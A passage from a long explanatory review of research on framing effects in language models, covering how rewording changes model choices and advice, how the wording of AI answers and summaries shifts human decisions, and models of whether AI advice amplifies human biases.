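Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four problems to 198 students at Penn State University, who could open up to four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. When students opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 percentage points before rounding.

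The students' gap is smaller than any of the models' gaps, but the two are hard to compare. Each student saw the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, always as losses, so the difference could come partly from the topic, the order or fatigue. A more basic problem is that running a model 120 times is more like questioning one person 120 times than questioning 120 people. Someone with a slight but steady preference would give nearly the same answer every time, so a wording that shifts that preference only slightly could produce a very large gap.

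The models could also open cards. With four cards, the gap fell to 10 points or less for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. It was still 32 points for Llama 4 Maverick, and it rose to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble. A model that had chosen the gamble under the loss wording may have switched to the sure option because of those reasons, without becoming less sensitive to the frame.

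Small changes in the text also mattered. Across the original wording and two paraphrases, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards, most of their remaining framing effect came from one version of one problem, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". That problem closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's original, which may have appeared many times in the models' training text. The mention of death may also have affected their answers.

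### A decision model whose choices hardly changed

Familiar problems may also have affected the results for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev receives a question with a list of options and returns a choice and a probability for each option, but does not write text. Imperatrice and colleagues tested version 1.13.0 between 30 September and 5 October 2026, using an original framing problem and an edited one. Each problem offered a sure outcome and a gamble with the same expected value.

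Framing had almost no effect on which option Jev chose. In the original problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 97% of runs with loss wording. The comparable human figures from 1981 are 72% and 22%. In the edited problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs.

Its probabilities were not. In the original problem, the loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34.3 percentage points on average. Jev also reports a confidence score, which for two options is

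confidence = 2 × (probability of the chosen option) − 1

The model's confidence fell from about 90% under the gain wording to between 16% and 25% under the loss wording. From these figures, the formula gives the sure option a probability of about 95% under the gain wording and about 60% under the loss wording. The sure option remained more likely under both wordings, so the choice rarely changed.

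In the edited problem, the loss wording had the opposite effect, lowering Jev's probability for the gamble by 10.7 points. Jev's probabilities shifted as people's choices do only on the well-known problem. It may have learned that pattern from text about the experiment, but we can't tell from one edited problem. Another test shows why results on familiar problems can mislead. Jev correctly answered a famous question about whether two things together can be more probable than one of them alone every time it was asked, but got an edited version wrong every time.

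A shift in probability can matter even when the choice stays the same, because software may act on the number. Imperatrice and colleagues imagine a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability of the preferred answer is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred answer would be the same.

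### Votes, yes-or-no questions and loaded descriptions

Most other experiments use looser kinds of framing. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026), Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families a life-or-death vote. Everyone alive chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B die if B gets less than half of the votes. One version of the question began by stating that choosing A guarantees survival, and the other emphasised that everyone survives if most people choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times.

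The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, and the seven Llama models went from 0% to 85%. Only the three DeepSeek models showed no significant change, going from 25% to 35%.

The researchers call the two versions logically equivalent, but each leaves a different fact for the reader to infer. The first never states that everyone survives if B wins, and the second never states that people who choose A are always safe. The result is a clear example of emphasis framing, but weaker evidence that models violate description invariance.

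In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether the wording of a yes-or-no question changes a model's advice. As an invented example, suppose a user has discovered that a colleague is stealing. They could ask "Should I report him?" or "Should I keep quiet?" A model that tends to answer "no" would advise silence in the first case and reporting in the second.

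Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in every model they tested except GPT-4o. The 490 people in their preregistered study showed no such bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The models also favoured doing nothing over acting more than people did. The paper's earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 among the models tested, all of which are now old.

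People don't share the bias towards "no", which counts against the theory that models simply copy human habits. The bias also can't explain the main result of FrameBench-HPS by itself, because the question there was the same in both versions. A model's answers to moral questions can depend on even smaller details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements are therefore unreliable.

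For this reason, an experiment on framing needs to measure how often answers change after a rewording that adds no frame. Hwang and colleagues did this with their three small models. They rewrote moral, medical and legal decisions, and conflicts between personal obligations, to stress different values, to contrast short-term with long-term consequences, or to make an option more vivid. These frames changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Plain paraphrases changed about 18%, an average of the published results for the three models and three kinds of frame. Vivid wording changed decisions no more often than a paraphrase did. Stressing different values had the largest effect, but some of those rewrites arguably changed the facts. In one example, a post "with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably treat those two posts differently.

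### Newer models and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice that two descriptions are equivalent. The most direct comparison, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, February 2026), seems to support this. The researchers gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. On their measure, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were hardly sensitive to gain and loss framing. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were very sensitive to it, more so than the human participants. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

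However, the measure does not seem to test whether preferences survive a rewording. Ge and colleagues define it as

consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of runs in which a model chooses a particular option. A model gets a perfect score if it always chooses the option when the payoffs are gains and never when they are losses. That makes sense only if the loss version turns every gain into an equal loss, which changes the outcomes as well as the words.

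Someone who calculates expected values prefers a 70% chance of winning $100, worth $70 on average, to a sure $60. If both options become losses, they prefer the sure loss of $60. Their choice reverses, so they score 1. Someone who follows prospect theory might take the sure $60 and then gamble to avoid the sure loss, which is also a reversal and also scores 1. The measure doesn't distinguish between these two people, which may be why humans did so well on it. The reasoning models' choices were close to those of an expected-value calculation, which is better evidence of steadiness because that calculation doesn't depend on wording.

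On FrameBench-HPS, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6% of groups, about the average for all seven models, although it was one of the steady reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' experiment. Reasoning may help mainly when there is something to calculate. Ge and colleagues gave exact payoffs, while the advice questions in FrameBench-HPS gave a probability of an unspecified "positive outcome".

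The voting experiment fits this explanation. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% between the two versions when models wrote out their reasoning, and from 5.4% to 81.1% when they did not. Working through the possible results shows that A is always safe for the person choosing it. But Wang and Zhang did not turn reasoning on and off at random, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

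Reasoning can also give a model grounds for following a cue. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, how far they agreed with statements attributed to different authors. DeepSeek Reasoner reported 85% agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It wrote in its reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. This isn't framing in the strict sense, because an author's nationality is extra information, but the statement itself was identical.

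Sensitivity to wording does not fall steadily with each new model. Among OpenAI's models in FrameBench-HPS, the share of changed recommendations fell from 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, then rose to 33.4% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the seven models, still changed its advice in more than a fifth of groups. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, so nobody has yet given the disease problem, in both wordings and with matched topics, to the models that should handle it best.

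## How the wording of a model's answer changes human decisions

Even if the wording of a question had no effect on a model, the model would still have to word its answer, and people act on the answer they read. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rhetorical misalignment" for advice whose presentation leads people to worse decisions than its information would support. The paper focuses mainly on factually accurate advice.

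In one example of framing, a physician reads either that "70% of patients improve" or that "30% of patients experience adverse effects". The two sentences are presented as descriptions of identical data, but a patient can improve and still have side effects, or fail to improve without having any, so a physician could reasonably react differently to them. An equivalent pair would be "70% improve" and "30% do not improve".

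### Putting a number on the damage

The measure starts from a doctor who must decide whether to give a treatment. Giving it has a positive payoff if it works and a negative payoff if it fails, and withholding it has a payoff of zero. Cheng and colleagues compare three average payoffs:

- R(no AI) is what the doctor achieves without the AI.
- R(ideal) is what an ideal reader would achieve, who receives the AI's answer and draws the right conclusion from it.
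- R(actual) is what the real reader of the same answer achieves.

The loss from rhetorical misalignment is

R(ideal) − R(actual)

and the benefit that the AI brings in practice is R(actual) − R(no AI).

Suppose the treatment is worth 10 if it works and −10 if it fails. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

1. Without the AI, the doctor knows only that the treatment works for 60% of patients. She treats everyone, and her average payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
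2. The AI reports which patients have a certain blood marker. Half of them do, and the treatment works for 90% of those patients but only 30% of the others. An ideal reader treats only the patients with the marker. Each of them is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 on average, so the payoff across all patients is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.
3. The AI's answer dwells on the 10% for whom the treatment fails, and the doctor withholds it from a quarter of the patients with the marker. Her payoff is 0.5 × 0.75 × 8 = 3.

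The loss is 4 − 3 = 1. The AI still helped, since it raised the doctor's payoff from 2 to 3, but she gained only half of what the information was worth. If the answer had made her too afraid to treat anyone, her payoff would have been 0, less than the 2 she would have had without the AI.

The measure counts every mistake the reader makes, including those the wording didn't cause. A doctor who is bad with probabilities might score 3.2 even after reading the plainest possible answer, and then the AI's wording would be responsible for only 0.2 of the loss. To find the effect of wording, researchers need to compare the same reader's payoff under the AI's wording and under a neutral version of the same information.

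### The study with medical exam questions

Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people online who said they had medical training or clinical experience. The questions came from official samples for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and each had one correct answer. Participants answered about six questions each, for a total of 939 answers. For each question, they chose an answer, read an analysis that one of eight models had written in advance, and could then change their answer.

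Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read the analyses. They became more confident in 35.9% of cases and less confident in 5.1%. These are the rates of harmful flips (from correct to incorrect) and helpful flips (the reverse), as shares of all answers:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 23.2% |
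| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 7.0% |

(The Tülu models are versions of the small Llama model with different further training.)

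Every model helped more often than it harmed. Harmful flips, in which a person changed a correct answer to a wrong one, averaged 2.81% of answers across the eight models. Fewer than half of people's initial answers were correct, so the rate among those was roughly 6%. The study is too small to rank the models on harm, because 2.81% of about 117 answers per model is only three or four flips.

The results also depended on whether the model's answer was right:

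| Person's first answer | Change | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | To the correct answer | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Correct | To an incorrect answer | 5.6% | 10.3% |

The 5.6% figure is the closest to rhetorical misalignment, because these people gave up a correct answer after reading an analysis that reached the same answer. The loss was larger when people started with an incorrect answer and the model was right, since they failed to reach the correct answer 63.6% of the time. The models were right in 65.0% of all trials, so people would have scored higher by always copying the model than they did by using their own judgement. An ideal reader would have followed good advice more often, so by the paper's own measure, most of the loss probably comes from advice that failed to persuade, and only a small part from harmful flips.

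### Whether the wording caused the flips

The paper concludes from this study that the models' language induced harmful decisions. The design can't establish that.

The study had no group that reconsidered without AI. Each person decided once before reading an LLM's analysis and again afterward, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a comparison between decisions with and without an LLM's help. But people change some of their answers whenever they get a second look. After people read an analysis that reached the wrong answer, 17.4% of their incorrect answers became correct. Some of these people may have found a useful fact in the flawed analysis, and others may have just thought again. If a group without AI had made harmful flips 2% of the time, the models would account for less than one percentage point of the 2.81%.

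The analyses also differed in the facts they included and the answers they reached, not just in their wording. The Tülu model with the most harmful flips was right only half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caused none, was right 93.4% of the time. Accuracy alone could explain the difference in harmful flips.

The evidence about wording comes from participants' written reasons for changing their answers. One participant had correctly chosen not to act on a patient's earwax because the patient could hear well, but switched after reading in the AI's analysis that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues say this is consistent with loss aversion, but it is also consistent with an ordinary response to a new argument, since the analysis raised a possibility that the participant had dismissed. Another participant abandoned a correct answer about cervical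 cancer after noticing a phrase about disruption of the cell cycle. Cheng and colleagues classify this change as anchoring.

Participants wrote these reasons after seeing the correct answers. Someone who has just learned that they abandoned a correct answer has a motive to blame the AI and may not remember accurately what persuaded them.

The researchers labeled 58.9% of the cases they coded as authority bias, by far the most common label, meaning that the person deferred to the AI as an expert or reliable source. But people who answer 46% of questions correctly are usually wise to defer to a model that answers 87% correctly. Such deference is also poor evidence about the effect of wording, because people who trust an AI's expertise might accept its answer however it is phrased.

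### Simulated readers with the same information

Cheng and colleagues ran a second experiment, without human participants, to separate wording from content. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a full analysis of each of 363 exam questions. LLMs then split each analysis into single claims and rewrote them neutrally. For example, a claim that a patient was a "perfect match" for a syndrome became a claim that the patient's symptoms were consistent with it. The eight models then presented the same claims in their own words.

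DeepSeek-V3.1 played two readers of the results. One prompt told it to reason by Bayes' rule, as an ideal reader would. The other told it to show six common biases, such as anchoring, overconfidence and sensitivity to gains and losses. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the experiment with shared information, and the last comes from one in which each model chose its own:

| Model | Ideal reader's accuracy | Biased reader's accuracy | Readers disagreed | Readers disagreed (own information) |
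|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.2% | 85.9% | 2.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.2% | 89.8% | 3.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 76.8% | 71.0% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 74.9% | 72.1% | 8.6% | 16.6% |

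With shared information, the two readers were almost equally accurate for the five larger models, while for the three small ones the biased reader did about 3 to 6 points worse. When GPT-5.1 chose its own information, the share of questions on which the readers disagreed rose from 1.1% to 9.9%. For the better models, the choice of facts therefore seems to matter more than their wording. (The shared facts came from the most accurate model, which may have made the questions easier.)

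Cheng and colleagues tested 12 variants of four open models, some trained on example answers and others also trained on people's preferences between answers. The accuracy gap between the readers ranged from 0.8 to 10.5 points, and each kind of further training widened it for some models and narrowed it for others.

The ideal reader's accuracy varied from 74.9% to 93.6% depending on which model wrote the answer, but it should have been about the same if the models had conveyed the same information. Either the small models left out or garbled some of the claims, or the ideal reader was itself sensitive to wording. Either problem undermines the attempt to isolate the effect of wording.

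The biased reader is also a problem, because Cheng and colleagues prompted it to be biased. They tested it on 60 simplified problems, each with a neutral version and six slanted ones. An LLM labelled the biased reader as showing the relevant bias in 91% of cases with neutral wording and in 92% to 94% with slanted wording, so the wording made almost no difference. The ideal reader also received this label in 87% of the neutral cases. In the main experiment, the biased reader showed anchoring in 94.0% of cases but loss aversion in only 11.0%, so the results are an especially poor guide to gain and loss framing.

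The experiment was designed to compare each model's wording with a neutral restatement of the same claims, which would have separated the effect of the wording from the reader's other mistakes. However, the paper gives no accuracy or disagreement figures for the neutral restatement. The remaining evidence is a difference between two prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is a reason to run the comparison with people but can't replace it.

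### Summaries that change the tone of their source

A summary has a source to check it against, which makes changes in framing easier to count. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, gave LLMs 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews to summarise. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The rate of framing change is

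(summaries whose label differs from the source's) / (all summaries)

The average was 26.42%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86% for the first four models in this table, and the researchers later added two newer ones:

| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
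| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |

This notion of framing is broad, since it includes summaries that change the tone by dropping facts. One reviewer called a Samsung tablet fun, fast, light and good for the price, but disliked its small storage and was returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the apps and the customisation, left out the speed, weight and price, and kept most of the complaints. The review was labelled neutral and the summary negative. Some readers might still consider the summary fair, since the reviewer was returning the tablet.

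Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's judgements matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent errors on a source and its summary, the two labels would differ in up to 1 − 0.92² = 15% of cases even if the tone never changed. That is about the rate of change measured for three of the models on reviews. Errors probably cause fewer differences than this, because they are unlikely to be fully independent: a text that is hard to classify usually has a summary that is too.

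Alessa and colleagues also tested the effect on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or LLM summaries for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The university and the paper both describe this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which is an increase of about 60% relative to 52%. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that the price people were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%.

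These figures come only from summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the earlier version's results, such changes appeared in about 4% of review summaries for each of the four models. If all other summaries had no effect, shoppers who read randomly chosen summaries would say yes about 1.3 points more often (0.04 × 32). The most common change for reviews was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. That change might well put buyers off, but the experiment didn't test it.

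The result is good evidence that people believe misleading summaries, but weaker evidence about framing. Someone who reads that a product is good, when the reviewer thought it was mediocre, has received false information.

One of the peer reviewers objected that human summarisers might change the tone just as often. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study could not settle this, but said human summaries are not a realistic alternative at the scale at which companies use LLMs. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares human and LLM summaries of news. Using 15,499 machine-labelled and 320 expert-labelled examples, it found that LLM summaries often contained more framing than those written by people, with especially high rates for science and public health. It measured whether a summary contained any framing, not whether its framing differed from the article's, so its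 figures are not comparable with the 26.42%.

### Experiments that change only the wording

Few experiments vary an AI's wording while holding its content constant and then measure what people do. Raters in the study by Zhang and colleagues noticed differences between a model's answers to questions framed as gains and questions framed as losses, but they did not have to make the decisions themselves. The stock-ranking experiment described earlier is one of the closest tests so far.

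*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which people judged whether claims were accurate. Some claims kept their original wording, and others were machine-rewritten to sound emotional or sensational, or to appeal to authority, prestige or general agreement. Across 2,400 judgements, the wording affected how people judged false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on true ones (p = 0.23). People who knew the topic well accepted false claims more often than chance when the wording was emotional or appealed to prestige, but they also did so with the original wording, so the rewriting may not have made the claims more convincing. Mentioning an authority or a consensus also gives readers a reason to believe a claim, so not all of these versions are equivalent.

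Expressions of doubt had a much larger effect in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026). When the researchers hedged all the wrong statements and no others, people's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of correct statements did not change significantly (79% before and 74% after). This shows what hedges could achieve if they were placed perfectly, which requires already knowing which statements are wrong.

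In a more realistic version, the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty and so missed some errors. People accepted 62% of the errors that the AI failed to hedge, compared with 56% when it never hedged. The difference is small, but a plausible reason for it is that plain statements sound more certain once the AI hedges others. A hedge is information about how far to trust a statement, so readers who respond to it are not violating description invariance.

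*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment, varies the content and the presentation of advice separately, which the study by Cheng and colleagues did not do. Participants choose a portfolio from 11 products and then receive either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a more conservative one from GPT-4o. Some see only the recommended weights, while others also read a rationale. The separation may be incomplete, because a rationale can add arguments as well as words.

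Alessa and colleagues' study also lacked a control group, which *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) included. Some of the 572 people in its final sample only gave advice. The rest decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person, or nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. The experiment did not vary the AI's wording, and people may have firmer views about charity than about radios. But the decisions involved real money, whereas the people who read Alessa and colleagues' summaries only said what they would buy.

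## Whether AI advice amplifies framing effects

AI models often change their advice when someone rewords a question, and people often follow that advice. These two findings don't show that AI makes people more susceptible to framing. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how AI advice changes the effect of gain and loss wording on people's decisions. Similar experiments on other biases have had mixed results.

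### The four groups a test needs

A test of amplification needs human participants, two frames, and groups with and without the aid for each frame. With invented figures for the share of people choosing the sure programme in the disease problem, the results might be:

| | Lives-saved version | Deaths version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| With AI | 67% | 33% | 34 |

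The gap has changed by 34 − 50 = −16 points, so in this example the AI has reduced the framing effect.

Testing whether AI advice amplifies a framing effect requires far more people than an ordinary framing experiment. About 63 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point gap between two wordings. Detecting a 10-point change in that gap takes about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. A small study that finds no amplification is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

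Measuring a model's own sensitivity to wording doesn't provide data for any of the four cells. Zhang and colleagues found that loss wording changed the models' recommendations in about a third of cases, but the study did not include users acting on those recommendations. Users might have ignored the recommendations, or the wording might have affected users even more if they had decided alone.

Evidence that AI is persuasive isn't enough to show that its advice amplifies framing effects. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the other. A chatbot with that much influence could shrink a framing effect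 by promoting the same option under both wordings.

In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) found that framing affected how people worked with an AI helper. Some participants, particularly those in a loss frame, trusted the helper too much and made worse choices as a result. To know whether the helper amplified the framing effect, we would also need to know how much the frame affects people without a helper.

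A chatbot might also amplify framing effects without giving any advice. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot give 1,648 people classic decision problems. Beforehand, some people answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare several musicians and remember their details, because the chatbot described later musicians by referring to earlier ones. People showed framing effects, and the harder conversation increased the measured biases in some of the problems. A long, tiring exchange with an adviser could have the same effect, regardless of what the adviser recommends.

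### A simple model of advice

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a share r of users adopt the aid's recommendation and the rest decide as they would have done alone. If H is the human framing effect and A is the aid's, both in percentage points, then

gap with AI = (1 − r) × H + r × A

If r = 0.4 and H = 50, an aid with an effect of 10 gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 points, as in the table above. An aid with an effect of 90 gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 66 points. In this model, an aid amplifies framing only if it is more sensitive to the frame than its users are. The share of users who follow it affects the size of the change but not its direction.

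Real models fall on both sides of that line. The next table keeps r at 0.4 but uses a human gap of 24 points, from DeKay's 2026 experiment. The models' gaps come from tests by Chandramouli and Gernand and by Imperatrice and colleagues.

| Aid | Its own gap in points | Combined gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| Jev, original problem | 3 | 16 |

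Running one model many times is a poor way to compare it with a crowd of people, but it suits this calculation because each user would receive one run of the same model. The figures are still only a guide, since the models in these tests were choosing for themselves and might answer differently when advising someone. Jev's 3 points also depend on the order of the options. It chose the gamble in 15 of 250 runs when the gamble was listed first, and never when the sure option was listed first.

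Better models will not necessarily reduce the effect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of LLMs with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. On questions about preferences, the larger and more advanced models answered more like humans. If A became equal to H, the formula would give a gap of H no matter how many people followed the advice.

The model also assumes that people are equally likely to follow the advice under both wordings. If they are not, even a consistent aid can amplify the framing effect. Suppose the aid always recommends the sure programme. Among people who would otherwise gamble, it persuades 60% of those who read about lives saved, because the advice fits the wording, but only 10% of those who read about deaths. The share choosing the sure programme rises from 75% to 90% under the lives-saved wording and from 25% to 32.5%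 under the deaths wording, so the gap grows from 50 to 57.5 percentage points. The property experts in the study by Bauer and colleagues behaved somewhat like this when they gave more weight to explanations that agreed with their beliefs.

Finally, an answer that dwells on deaths may affect people who read it but reject its recommendation. In the example with an aid effect of 10, the gap among these users would have to rise from 50 points to about 77 before the overall gap exceeded 50. If the aid was as sensitive to framing as its users, any rise would amplify the effect. The gap among these users could also fall, for instance if the answer mentioned both the survivors and the deaths.

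### Counting the same frame twice

People may also treat the AI's answer as a second opinion when it is based on the same information as their own. Suppose a patient has no initial view on whether a new treatment is better than the usual one. She reads a report that describes the treatment by its survival rate and concludes that the odds are 2 to 1 that it is better, a probability of 67%. An AI that has read only the same report also puts the odds at 2 to 1.

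The AI's view adds nothing, so she should stay at 67%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds:

2 × 2 = 4, or 4 to 1, which is 4/5 = 80%

If the report had used mortality figures and moved both the patient and the AI to odds of 1 to 2, the same mistake would have taken her from 33% to 20%. The gap between the two frames would have grown from 33 percentage points to 60. The simple model would have predicted no amplification, because the AI in this example is no more sensitive to the frame than the patient is.

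This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when it makes AI advice harmful. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from three sources: background knowledge, private information and the AI's advice. Each source has a precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, so a higher precision means more reliable information. Call these precisions b, h and a. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared error is

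- for the person alone: 1 / (b + h)
- for a person who ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

Let b and h both be 1 and the overlap be 0.7. Alone, the person has an error of 0.5. With a weak AI, a = 0.5, the error is

1/2.5 + (2 × 0.7 × 0.5)/2.5² = 0.400 + 0.112 = 0.512

The advice has slightly increased her error, although someone who allowed for the overlap could have used it to reach an error of about 0.486. With a stronger AI (a = 1), her error falls to 0.489, so the advice helps despite the double counting.

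If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the advice always helps. If more than half overlaps, the advice helps only when a is greater than (b + h)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in this example. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly constant as models improve, because a better model collects new and familiar information in about the same proportions as a weaker one.

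The paper is theoretical and doesn't deal with framing. It assumes that information is noisy but not slanted, whereas a frame slants the shared information in the same direction for both parties. Chatbots seem especially prone to this problem because the user usually supplies the description. A patient who has read about a 10% death rate will probably type that figure into her question. The model may answer with a warning, which she may take as confirmation of her fears even though it partly reflects her own wording. The paper cites experiments in which people neglected correlation between other kinds of sources, so it is plausible that they make the same mistake with chatbots, but how often they do is unknown.

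### Feedback between human and AI bias

The best-known evidence that AI can amplify human bias comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Its experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.

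The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. It labelled 65% of new groups of faces as more sad. Then 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the model's answers. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time alone and 56.3% of the time with the AI, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for each group, so they had picked up the bias and were not just copying.

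Other participants saw answers from people who had learned from the original judgements, and some participants received a false description of where the answers came from. These are the increases in "more sad" answers over people's own starting level, in percentage points:

| | Told the answers came from an AI | Told the answers came from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers really came from the AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
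| Answers really came from people | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Both the AI's answers and the AI label made people more biased over time. The label's effect doesn't necessarily mean that people trusted the AI irrationally, since they may reasonably expect software to be good at such a task.

The AI exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every group more sad. If the faces don't help predict the label, a model makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common answer.

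A model that has learned to give the most common human answer to each version of the disease problem could either amplify or erase the framing effect. Among Tversky and Kahneman's participants, 72% chose the sure programme in one version and 22% in the other. A model that matched their most common answers would always choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, widening the gap from 50 points to 100. In DeKay's experiment, 76% and 52% chose the sure option, so the model would choose it both times and show no framing effect.

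Glickman and Sharot found similar effects in other tasks. Participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and their estimates rose after they worked with an algorithm that always guessed too high. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. In another task, people picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

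The researchers repeated the dot and photograph results with new participants, but no independent team seems to have directly replicated them. The researchers also did not train a second AI on the judgements of people who had used the first, so the experiments don't show small errors growing over many rounds of training and use. It is also unknown how long the bias lasts after people stop using the AI.

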